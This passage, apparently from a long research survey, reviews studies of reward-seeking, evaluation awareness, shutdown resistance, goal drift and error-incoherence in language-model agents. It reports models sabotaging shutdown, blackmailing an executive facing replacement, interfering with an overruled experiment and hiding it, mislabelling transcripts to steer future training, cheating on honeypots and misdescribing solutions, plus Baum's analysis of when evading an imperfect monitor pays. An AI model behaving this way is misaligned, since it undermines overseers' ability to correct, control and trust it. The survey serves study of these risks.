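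Coding style has little moral weight, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the comparison with honesty. The documents for one copy described a grader that rewarded completing tasks at any cost and a leadership that demanded honesty, and the other copy's documents described the reverse. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. In the other, the model can avoid bad consequences for itself only by falsifying regulatory reports. The early checkpoint behaved much the same under both beliefs. The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader rewarded.

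Critics have pointed to several weaknesses in the method. On three of four broader sets of coding tasks, the version trained to flatter users followed the user's preference no more often than the grader's. The method may therefore miss some preferences, or the training may not have fully instilled the preference for pleasing users. A firm policy on for-loops may also seem an odd thing for OpenAI's leadership to have, which could make a model more likely to disregard the leadership's wishes. The method measures only behaviour, so it doesn't show how the network represents a grader.

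The ordinary gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released after safety training, still favoured the grader, with a gap of 33 points. This complicates the simplest reading of the o3 results, in which ability training creates reward-seeking and safety training removes it.

Evidence from one of Anthropic's models suggests that the effect may often be shallow. When the company suppressed the model's representations of grader awareness, the model dropped some habits of style and presentation that graders tend to reward, but serious misbehaviour did not increase noticeably. If the model had behaved well only because it expected a grader, it should have misbehaved more, although the researchers may not have suppressed the expectation completely.

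### A grade for now or for later

Højmark and colleagues' definition of a reward-seeker covers both a model that wants a good grade for its own sake and a model that wants one because a bad grade would lead developers to change it. The second kind would be coherent over a much longer period, because it has a further goal that it expects to pursue after training, whereas the first kind's aim ends with the task.

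One experiment seems to favour the view that models reason about graders in order to please them, rather than to protect a long-term goal. OpenAI asked a late checkpoint of a model for a random odd number and included a stray block of data in which a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should please the grader and answered 4. In related tests, the model sometimes followed such hints even after the prompt warned that people would review its reasoning, and in some traces it dismissed the warning as a bluff. A model protecting a long-term goal would do better to answer honestly, because cheating openly makes its developers more likely to retrain it.

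A researcher who studied these checkpoints disagrees. The model had not yet been through safety training, so it had little reason to expect cheating to have bad consequences for it. It could also reason correctly that developers release models that cheat. Both kinds of reward-seeker think about reward equally often, so frequent thoughts about reward don't show which kind a model is. The researcher doubts that this model was pursuing a hidden long-term goal, but only because it was too weak to do so coherently.

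Even the first kind of reward-seeker is coherent if we count "whatever the current grader rewards" as one goal, as with the agent that served each recruiter's wishes. Its concrete aims on one task could still be the opposite of its aims on the next.

### From one environment to another

Learning to hack can change a model's behavior well beyond the tasks that taught it, as Anthropic found in a 2025 experiment. According to *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, which quotes the company's summary, Anthropic's researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to hack and trained it on real coding tasks. The model learned to hack, and at the same point in training it began to consider malicious goals, cooperate with bad actors and sabotage research.

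How the researchers described hacking to the model mattered as much as the hacking itself. When they presented it as acceptable during training, the model still learned to hack but did not become misaligned in other ways. Strict instructions against hacking made sabotage and lying more likely, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. Besides learning to hack, the model seems to have learned something about what sort of agent it was, and an agent that knowingly breaks the rules in one place may break them elsewhere.

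This spread of bad behaviour isn't reward-seeking in any simple sense, because no grader rewarded the model for helping a bad actor. It also doesn't always appear in models that reason about graders. OpenAI ran some of Anthropic's tests on its o3 checkpoints, found no misbehaviour, and saw no sign of a villainous persona in the checkpoints' traces. Those checkpoints had rarely hacked successfully in training, which may explain the difference.

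Anthropic has also deliberately trained a reward-seeking model, which reportedly did some very bad things (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI*). Such a model can show what a strong reward-seeker is capable of, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains why ordinary training might push a model in this direction. In Baum's scenarios, an agent earns a reward for completing a mission and loses some if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. In a simple version, let *s*ₕ be the agent's chance of success within the rules, *s*ᵥ its chance if it breaks them, *d* the chance that the monitor notices, and *c* the penalty. If success is worth 1, breaking the rules pays when

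$$s_v - d\,c > s_h$$

Suppose the agent succeeds 40% of the time within the rules and 90% of the time outside them, and the penalty for a caught violation equals the reward for success. Breaking the rules then yields more reward on average if the monitor catches fewer than half of the violations. In that case, training favours agents that treat a safety rule as an obstacle rather than as a clue to what the developers want. It can also favour reasoning that justifies breaking the rule, even if no grader reads it, because agents that reason this way break the rule and get more reward.

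A better monitor can reverse the inequality, but Baum argues that further training may make the agent better at avoiding detection. Safety training may not help either if the agent can distinguish it from task training, since the agent can then learn to follow the rules only during safety training. The analysis shows which behaviour the rewards favour. Whether a given model learns that behaviour depends on how often its training tasks offer a violation that increases expected reward, which Baum's argument does not establish.

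Meinke and Baum both apply this kind of explanation to a real case, an AI model's unauthorized cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Meinke argues that training had surely never rewarded an attack on that company, so the model must have worked out that the attack would lead to a high score. This argument rules out a narrow habit fairly well, but the model could still have simply wanted to finish the task in its prompt and taken whatever steps helped.

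Anthropic has also had incidents, and says its pre-release checks did not reveal such severe misalignment. It has since added a misconfigured security exercise that no one can solve within the rules. This resembles the accidental case at AISI, where a model kept searching for a way around an impossible task.

### A notice that the task is a test

If a model behaves well because it expects a grader, telling it that it is being tested should change what it does. peralice tried this in November 2026 with the notice that cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The task was a honeypot, an artificial situation with a conspicuous chance to cheat. Because runs are expensive, peralice tested only the wording change that had looked most revealing in earlier work.

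Fable 5.2 may have reacted this way because it seeks reward and expects a benchmark of behaviour to reward honesty, or because it took the notice as a sign that the user cares about how it does the task. Højmark and colleagues' approach could distinguish these explanations. If the model believed that the benchmark rewarded cheating, a reward-seeker should cheat more after reading the notice, while a model trying to respect the user's wishes should not.

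Fable 5.2's good behaviour was also less consistent than it first looked. On a benchmark peralice's group is developing, it cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, and almost never in most of the environments. In some of the remaining cases, which peralice first suspected were grader mistakes, the model had misdescribed its solutions, giving slightly different numbers from those in its code. It also exploited a flaw in a published programming task that wasn't designed as a honeypot. Peralice concluded that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

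Anthropic's own tests show how common such awareness has become. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, draws on the system card that the company published with Claude Mythos 5.2. An automated investigator examined the model's internal activity during safety tests and judged that, in 43% of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema points out that the company gives almost no estimate of how the choices changed. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might treat the scenario as fiction and behave worse.

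### Resistance to being switched off

The clearest experiments on instrumental steps involve shutdown. In 2025 Palisade Research gave models a series of easy math problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that it could continue, sometimes even when it had been instructed to accept a shutdown.

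Google DeepMind's interpretability team repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro and read its traces. The model was trying to complete what it took to be its main job, and it often suspected that the situation was a puzzle in which getting past the shutdown was the real task. When the team stated plainly that accepting a shutdown took priority over the problems, the model stopped resisting, as did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini when given the same wording. The models also complied when the shutdown was scheduled for after they had finished.

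A model with a strong wish to survive should not have given in so easily. A Palisade researcher has since agreed that the resistance comes largely from a drive to complete tasks, and added that Palisade never claimed to have found a survival instinct.

Researchers still disagree about how reassuring this is. Some argue that an agent that resists shutdown to finish its task is reasoning just as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. It needs no lasting goal, because a new copy can find the same reason to resist in every session, whatever its task. On this view, an instruction about shutdown addresses only one of many possible harmful steps. Others answer that if the goal comes from the prompt, developers can also use the prompt to limit how the agent pursues it. They say a goal that the model carried from one session to the next would be harder to control with instructions.

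To tell these apart, an experiment has to remove the unfinished task. Another group of researchers had models check the prime factors of large numbers and warned them that they would be shut down after the current problem, without mentioning any later problems. o3 tried to prevent the shutdown in 27% of runs when it saw the shutdown script at the start, in 11% when it saw the script at the end, and in none when it never saw the contents. These attempts would not have helped with any problem that the prompt mentioned, though o3 may have assumed that more would follow. Three Claude models never resisted, but the group ran each of them only five times per condition.

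In Anthropic's best-known experiment from the same year, models acting as an email assistant in a fictional company learned that a newer system would replace them and that they could blackmail the executive responsible. Most blackmailed the executive even when the prompt gave them no goal and they were assured that the replacement would have the same priorities. Some reasoned that they had served the company well, some distrusted the assurances, and some wrote that self-preservation mattered. Anthropic could not tell how much of this came from a wish to survive and how much from poor reasoning or suspicion of the setup.

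Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since made substantial progress against misbehaviour in these particular tests.

In Gema and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, more reasoning changed what models said about shutdown, but in different directions for different models.

### Protecting values and other models

Lynch and colleagues searched simulated workplaces for newer kinds of misalignment. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company works on an experiment that would remove a model's internal representations of introspection. Files in its workspace show that it has objected twice and that the project's leader has overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 acted secretly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Many of those ten blocked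 or changed the experiment without permission but told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20 runs.

Interfering did not help with the assigned task, so the agent was acting on some other concern. But much of that concern came from the scenario, which gave the agent a history of objections, and an agent that reads its own earlier protests may continue in the same character. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. Lynch and colleagues had adjusted the scenario until it produced striking failures, so the rates don't show how common the behaviour is elsewhere.

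Their second experiment was much better controlled. A model acting as a judge read a transcript in which another model refused an instruction, and labeled the other model compliant or non-compliant. All 18 transcripts showed a Claude model declining to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". The researchers changed one sentence about how the developer would use the labels.

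In the standard version, the developer would train future models to avoid whatever the judge labelled non-compliant, so a truthful label would teach models not to refuse. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of its 90 judgements and Opus 4.8 in 74.4%. In the reversed version, the developer would train against whatever the judge labelled compliant, so a truthful label would preserve the refusals. The error rates fell to 16.7% for Mythos Preview and 3.3% for Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview's rate was 27.8% without the sentence stating how the labels would be used. Since the transcripts were the same each time, the stated consequence must have caused most of the errors.

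A wrong label here is an instrumental step. The prompt asks only for an accurate judgement, but the judge gives up accuracy to influence how a developer trains a later model. In some traces, Opus 4.8 described that later model as a future version of itself. Mislabelling for this reason comes closer to pursuing a lasting goal than anything in the shutdown experiments, because the intended benefit falls outside the current task. It is also the opposite of what reward-seeking would produce, since a grader would presumably reward accurate labels.

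It is unclear how lasting the goal is. When the researchers spelled out that even an ethical refusal counted as non-compliance, Mythos Preview's error rate fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, and it usually declined to give a usable label. Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92.2% of the time under the same instruction. Letting the judges decline also reduced the errors, but Sonnet 4.6 still chose the false label in 26.7% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 16.7%, even though declining would have been honest.

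Judges from other companies had far lower error rates in the standard version, from 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14.4% for Kimi K2.6. But Lynch and colleagues had picked behaviour that Claude models tend to care about, so different transcripts might have revealed different biases.

Fortune (2026) reports on related work at the University of California in which models acted to keep other models from being shut down, and did so more often when they knew the other models existed. The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating human concern for others or may have a general aversion to harming other agents, neither of which requires a model to have self-interested goals.

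A third scenario in Lynch and colleagues' study shows how unsteady such motives can be. A company founder asks an agent on his laptop for help closing the company, and the files suggest that he is hiding a payment to himself. GPT-5.5 changed records in his favour in 13 of 20 runs. In at least one other run, it helped him at first, then found stronger evidence, disobeyed him and warned the investors. An agent firmly committed to either the founder or the investors would not have switched between them.

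In the judging experiment, Opus 4.8 gave the false label in 50.0% of cases with a limit of 10,000 tokens per judgement, and in 74.4% after the researchers raised the limit to 32,000. The smaller limit had cut off many judgements while the model was still deliberating, and these counted as no label. With more tokens, Opus 4.8 could finish, and it mostly gave the false label. This doesn't show that longer reasoning changed its judgements, because nobody knows which label it would have chosen if it had answered earlier.

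## Measuring whether longer reasoning makes behaviour more consistent

To find out whether a model behaves consistently, researchers have to give it the same task many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) did this with reasoning models in *The Hot Mess of AI* to test the hypothesis that Sohl-Dickstein, one of the team, had put forward in 2023. They asked whether a failing model fails the same way each time, as an agent with a wrong goal would, or differently.

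### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Suppose a model answers the same question many times with a number *y*, and the right answer is *t*. The average squared error has two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(y-t)^2\big]}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{(\bar y - t)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\bar y)^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

where *ȳ* is the model's average answer. Bias captures a mistake that the model repeats, and variance captures how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, with both summed over all the questions *i*:

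$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers scatter around the right one.

Error-incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise even as a model's answers become more consistent. The table compares two hypothetical models on a question whose correct answer is 0.

| Model | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
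|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 3 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Newer | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

The newer model's answers vary less and lie much closer to the target. It still scores as less coherent, because its bias fell by far more than its variance.

For coding tasks, the researchers set the target for each unit test at 1, meaning a pass. If a model's programs pass a test with probability *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which add up to 1 − *p*. Error-incoherence on that test is therefore *p*, the pass rate. Over several tests, it depends on how the failures are spread. A model that always passes one of two tests and never passes the other scores 0, while a model that passes each of them half the time scores 0.5. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers use a similar formula based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and two other formulas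 gave the same pattern.

### Thirty attempts at each question

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, all from 2025, with at least 30 attempts at every question. The questions came from GPQA, the general-knowledge test MMLU, and a set about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it would accept being switched off. The coding tasks were 500 problems from SWE-bench. On the two knowledge tests, they put ten different sets of sample questions in the prompt and made three attempts with each, so part of the variance comes from sensitivity to the prompt. They also asked the leading models for the probability of each option, so that answers could reflect uncertainty instead of a guess.

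When they sorted the questions by average trace length, error-incoherence rose with length in every model and on every kind of task. But models write longer traces on harder questions, where their accuracy was lower. To allow for this, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the half with longer traces. Splitting the coding runs by number of actions gave the same result.

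On one of the questions about being switched off, Sonnet 4 alternated between the two possible answers on almost every attempt, although the researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest. This suggests caution in interpreting Gema and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning lowered the share of Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off. A share near one half could come from a model with firm but different views on different questions, or from a model that answers many of the questions both ways.

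Larger reasoning budgets had a different effect from naturally longer traces. The OpenAI models ran at low, medium and high effort, and Sonnet 4 ran with budgets from 1,024 to about 16,000 tokens. Larger budgets improved accuracy, and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. This fall was much smaller than the gap in error-incoherence between naturally short and long traces.

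OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how these settings work, so the researchers could only suggest that a larger budget helps a model backtrack and correct mistakes. They looked for signs of this in Qwen3's traces by counting how often "Wait" occurred relative to trace length. On GPQA, the count had no clear relation to error-incoherence, while on MMLU, error-incoherence was higher when "Wait" was more frequent. This count is only a weak test of backtracking.

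Averaging several attempts had the clearest effect. The researchers collected 320 attempts by o4-mini at each GPQA question, grouped them into ensembles of up to 32, and averaged the probabilities within each ensemble. As theory predicts, variance fell in proportion to 1/*E*, where *E* is the size of the ensemble, and bias stayed the same:

$$\text{error-incoherence}(E) = \frac{\text{variance}/E}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}/E}$$

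For the newer model in the table, an ensemble of 32 would cut the error from 1 to 0.27 and error-incoherence from 0.75 to 0.09. Nearly all the remaining error would come from mistakes the model makes consistently. Agents often can't use this method, because actions such as sending an email can't be repeated 32 times and averaged.

On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not. Trace length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

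The team also trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimizer. Given a point on a bowl-shaped surface in four dimensions, the network had to predict the next small step towards the bottom. Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own. Larger networks ended closer to the bottom, and bias shrank faster than variance as size increased. The networks seem to have learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. Each network always took its most probable step, so the variance came from different starting points, not from repeated attempts.

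Hägele and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the coherent pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry.

### Objections to the measure and the conclusion

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* accepts that error-incoherence rises with task length, but disputes most of the conclusions the team drew from that result. It also objects to the measure's original name, "incoherence", which appears in the conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* and which many readers took to mean an agent that undermines its own plans. One of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion, and the team changed it. The researcher suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name and listed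 things the study had not measured, including whether a model's errors within one long transcript agree with each other.

That omission matters a great deal for the argument about goals. An agent that steadily pursued a different wrong goal in each run would have high error-incoherence, although each run would look purposeful. But an agent would score as perfectly coherent if it wandered in the same way on every run.

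Critics also objected to how the team described the effect of model size. In the Gemma 3 results, error-incoherence fell as models got larger on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly only on the hardest group. In its revised summary, the team describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, which fits the data better than the original emphasis on larger models being less coherent.

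Comparing attempts at the same question controls for differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't rule out every other explanation. One critic points out that a short argument may make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long one can support more. Longer traces would then end in more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model was answering. Early confusion could also cause both the long traces and the varied answers, as it could in Gema and colleagues' comparison of sampled responses.

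*Value Leakage* (2026) documents a similar problem. It examines how models' values slant their numerical estimates, using questions where one side of a threshold is "bad". In Claude Opus 4.7, longer traces went with less slanted estimates on 8 of 9 questions. But most models reasoned for longer, and made more estimates along the way, when their first estimate happened to fall on the bad side. The first estimate could therefore explain both the longer trace and the smaller slant, without longer thinking making the model fairer.

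The budget experiment is better evidence of the effect of reasoning depth than the naturally long traces, because the researchers set the budget themselves. It suggests that added depth makes errors slightly more consistent. Naturally long traces tend to come with less predictable answers, but the two results are compatible, because a long trace can be a sign of unpredictability without causing it.

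The largest disagreement is over what the results imply for much more capable systems. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of almost 1, and the critic asks why this should reassure anyone that the model won't pursue a harmful goal. One of the researchers replied that such a model would be safer, because any goal it pursued against its training would change from one attempt to the next.

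Another objection is that the study leaves out models that deliberately hide their goals. The researcher answered that scheming counts as bias, since the model would consistently bring about an outcome its developers don't want. That is true when the model acts on its goal. But if it behaves well during tests, the tests will record small, ordinary errors and won't show how it behaves at other times.

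Some of the criticism concerns the theoretical argument made by Hägele and colleagues. They note that systems that optimize one fixed objective are a vanishingly small fraction of all systems that change over time, so developers should not expect to get one without considerable effort. Critics answered that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare among them, and training produces them anyway. Developers are also making a considerable effort to build models that can finish long tasks.

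A commenter defended the study's relevance by arguing that if training tended to produce a powerful general ability to plan before it had fixed the right aim, failures should be consistent, because a good planner with a wrong aim doesn't act at random. Mostly inconsistent failures would then count against that account of training. The reasoning is sound, but the experiments provide only weak evidence for it. In the optimizer experiment, the small networks had high bias because they couldn't follow the right path, not because they were heading somewhere else.

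The team acknowledges that bias can only be measured against a known target, so it used tasks with right answers, unit tests or an exact objective. For open-ended versions of the questions about attitudes, it could only convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measure how far the answers spread. The spread generally grew with the length of the reasoning, but this can't show whether the answers were wrong in a consistent direction. The team also acknowledges that it did not investigate why longer runs become less predictable.

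They also warn about badly specified rewards. Bias can come from a gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, or between that objective and what the developers intended. They think their tasks had almost no gap of the second kind. Where one exists, it should account for a growing share of the error as models improve.

Suppose the newer model's average answer of 0.5 comes entirely from a faulty training objective whose best answer is 0.5 instead of 0. A still better model might keep that average and cut its variance to 0.01. Its error would be 0.26 and its error-incoherence 0.04 when measured against the right answer, but it would have no bias and an error-incoherence of 1 when measured against the faulty objective. The same applies to a model that reliably exploits a flawed checker, so the study's results on clean tasks don't predict how consistent reward hacking will be.

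### Repeating an agent's whole task

Agents can reach the same result by different routes, so researchers have measured the consistency of both. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, run an agent several times on each of *T* tasks and record its success rate *p*ₜ on task *t*. Their outcome consistency is

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2$$

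Outcome consistency is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, but its error-incoherence on the same record would be 0.9, close to the maximum. Outcome consistency describes all the agent's runs, while error-incoherence describes only the makeup of its failures, so an agent can look consistent on one measure and incoherent on the other.

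The researchers compare the routes an agent takes in different runs by how often it uses each kind of action and in what order. If one run consists of searching, reading, editing and testing, and another leaves out the reading, the two sequences differ by one step in four, so their similarity is 0.75. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, the researchers found that agents' overall reliability, which includes consistency, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, much less than accuracy. Because this result compares different models, it can't isolate the effect of reasoning depth.

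An agent that takes different routes may still have the same goal, but it is harder to predict. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) reports that four set-ups with reasoning behaved inconsistently on 38% to 74% of repeated tasks. In the three that counted reasoning separately, planning took more than 95% of the tokens the model generated, on a task whose plan never changed. The agent worked out the same procedure each time instead of saving it. The paper proposes that agents save procedures that work and run them as fixed scripts. This would make agents more consistent by replacing search, whereas according to the argument about coherent goals, consistency should come from more search.

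Raising the effort level also changes more than the amount of search. According to *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), agents at a higher setting often solve more tasks but fail some that they solved at a lower one, and they approach the work differently. Some of these failures must be due to chance. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task at either setting, a quarter of comparisons will show a success at low effort and a failure at high effort. The paper acknowledges that no single run is conclusive, but these failures recur across models and benchmarks.

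### Plans inside the network

None of these measures tests whether a model has a goal or a plan. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* searches for both in a simple setting. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, sees a maze drawn in text and moves one square at a time towards a goal square. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity just before it began to reason and just before it named its move. They then trained small networks, called probes, to predict the maze's layout and the agent's later moves from this activity.

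The best probe identified the next move 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% of the time after it, compared with 25% for a random guess. For sequences of five or more moves, the probe did better with the activity from before the reasoning, but even then it got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The probes' accuracy in reconstructing the maze also fell, from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it.

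Reasoning therefore seems to have concentrated the network's activity on the immediate choice at the expense of the longer plan. The agent may still have been pursuing its goal, since the maze remains in the prompt and the agent can plan afresh at every step. A longer plan may also be in the text of the trace, which the probes didn't cover. It is also unclear whether the activity measured by the probes determines the moves, because the moves changed only when the researchers altered that activity in every layer at once. The study covers one fairly small model, and it compares the states before and after reasoning without varying how long the model reasoned.

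The agent's mistakes revealed more about its goal. On average, about 58% of its wrong moves would have been right in the maze that the probes reconstructed from its internal activity, so many of its errors look like sensible moves based on a mistaken picture of the maze.

In other mazes, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key, a simple instrumental step that it always took. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards it. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from games that keys are worth having. An observer who saw only the locked-door runs could easily mistake this habit for planning.

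### Effort towards a given goal

An agent may have a clear goal and still not try very hard to reach it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* compared the results of eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with the best each could achieve with its abilities. The tasks included building the tallest tower possible and dividing blocks between two towers of nearly equal height. In some versions, the agents also had to carry out the building while one action in five went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted them.

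Most models were not fully goal-directed, especially when they had to gather information. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. Its problem was failing to act on a correct judgement, not a lack of candidate plans.

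The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across the tasks. It also mostly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that willingness to make an effort is a fairly stable trait of a model. Telling a model to "really go for it" raised its performance, and telling it that its answer didn't matter lowered it. Even with encouragement, models performed well below what they were capable of.

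These results provide little evidence about depth. The researchers also tried reasoning models, but in early 2025 these often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them, which made a systematic test difficult. The study also measured only effort towards the goal in the prompt, not towards any goal the model might have acquired in training. A model that had learned to keep its answers short would seem to put little effort into building towers, even if it pursued brevity with complete consistency.

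### Goal drift

Over a long task, an agent can also drift from its assigned goal to another. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simulated investment firm in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. The agent's overall instructions, called the system prompt, tell it either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The agent then receives news stories and emails from colleagues and investors that favor the opposite aim, but no order to change course. If an undisturbed agent puts 80% of its budget into stocks that suit its goal and an agent under pressure puts in 60%, the drift score is 0.2.

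All four models, none of which was a reasoning model, drifted in both directions. With a plain prompt, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was emissions. A prompt that strongly emphasised the goal reduced drift significantly in every model, and with it the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, held to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens. In another version, agents had to pursue the opposite aim temporarily as a means to their real one, then switch back. They drifted more the longer this phase lasted. The researchers found signs that, as the context grows, agents increasingly continue the pattern of their own earlier actions.

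Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, including standard and thinking versions of both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With a strong prompt, only GPT-4o mini, which the original study had also tested, drifted over 30 steps. The researchers then had the other models continue from the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and several kept drifting.

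Thinking generally helped at this point. The standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the drift, while the reasoning models resisted it better. But the thinking versions of Gemini and Claude usually named the right goal but struggled to act on it effectively, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. In a harder version with a temporary goal, thinking helped Gemini but not Claude. Many models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the stocks they had bought under the old goal.

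The researchers also changed the goal outright by rewriting the system prompt after 15 steps. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal, while the thinking version switched to the new one. This is the clearest case in which reasoning changed what a model pursued, and it did so by making the model more responsive to its current instructions. The thinking version was more coherent if we take the model's goal to be following the prompt, but less coherent if we take it to be the profits it had been pursuing. Each setting had only ten runs, and results varied a good deal from run to run.

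Agents sometimes drift in a consistent direction. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents by giving them a rule and a series of 12 programming jobs. Some rules protected security or privacy, and others conflicted with them, such as a rule to write passwords directly into the code. The code included comments with arguments for breaking the rule. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 broke rules that conflicted with security or privacy much more often than rules that protected them. In one test, GPT-5 mini was told to put speed ahead of repeated security checks. It obeyed at first, but by the ninth job it broke the rule in every run.

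GPT-5 mini moved steadily towards a value it had probably learned in training, and it moved further as the arguments accumulated. This drift looks more like a lasting preference than noise, although scoring only obedience would make these agents look inconsistent. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, gave way mainly when comments argued against privacy. The rules were somewhat contrived, and a careful human programmer might also have objected to putting passwords in the code.

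The remedy depends on how an agent loses its goal. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes commitment drift, in which the goal is missing from the text that the model reads later in the run, from binding drift, in which the goal is still there but the model loses track of which object it refers to. In binding drift, an agent told to delete the old backup might remember the instruction but confuse the old backup with a newer one. Longer reasoning might help it sort out this confusion by rereading the text, but can't bring back an instruction that is no longer there.

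Training can help an agent remember its instructions over a long run, as OpenAI found with its long-running model. But an agent that runs for longer has more opportunities for unwanted actions. If it has a 0.1% chance of an unwanted action at each step, independently of the others, the chance of at least one is about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. A longer run can therefore lead to more harm even if the chance at each step stays the same, and better memory for instructions reduces the risk only if it lowers that chance.
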